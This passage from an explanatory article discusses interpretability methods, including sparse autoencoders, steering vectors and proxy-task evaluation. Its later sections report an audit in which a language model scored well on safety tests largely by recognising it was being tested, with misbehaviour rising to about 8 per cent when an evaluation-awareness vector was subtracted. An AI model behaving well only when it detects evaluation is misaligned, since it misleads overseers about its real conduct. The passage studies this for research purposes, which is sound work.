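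In the second autoencoder, the two features still contain all the information about sentiment and topic, and a probe could recover either concept perfectly. But turning up one feature would change both sentiment and topic. So a guarantee that the features contain the concepts in some linear mixture is not enough for steering with one feature.

Real concepts may not meet the conditions. For example, a switch from active to passive voice does not obviously vary in size. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods at finding features that correlate with known concepts. But they were less selective on average than Top-K autoencoders on both models. This comparison is not quite fair because the two types used different layers.

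### Does a useful feature need a guarantee?

Many researchers would answer that a feature that works for steering doesn't need this kind of proof. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend judging a method by its success on a proxy task, a measurable task chosen because success would indicate progress towards the real goal. They also advise starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and adding complexity only when these fail.

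Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent on existing tests, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Exposing this problem, which the ordinary tests had missed, did not require proving that the vector was the model's only representation of evaluation.

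The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team now thinks it learned little from those scores. It learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false.

Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures on unfamiliar data: edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors can become unreliable on new kinds of input. They argue instead that success on a proxy task justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Knowing the conditions under which a feature matches a concept would help researchers predict such failures before they use the feature.

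How much this matters for the Sonnet audit depends on what the researchers conclude from it. They can report that the edited model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of tests, and treat this as a reason to investigate further, without any guarantee about what else the edit changed. The stronger claim, that the unedited model would misbehave that often if it did not recognise a test, holds only if the edit reduces the model's awareness of being evaluated without also changing, say, its willingness to cause harm. The low selectivity scores for autoencoder features show that such side effects are a real possibility. Researchers can look for them by subtracting equally large vectors for unrelated concepts and by measuring the edited model's behaviour on tasks where awareness of evaluation should make no difference.
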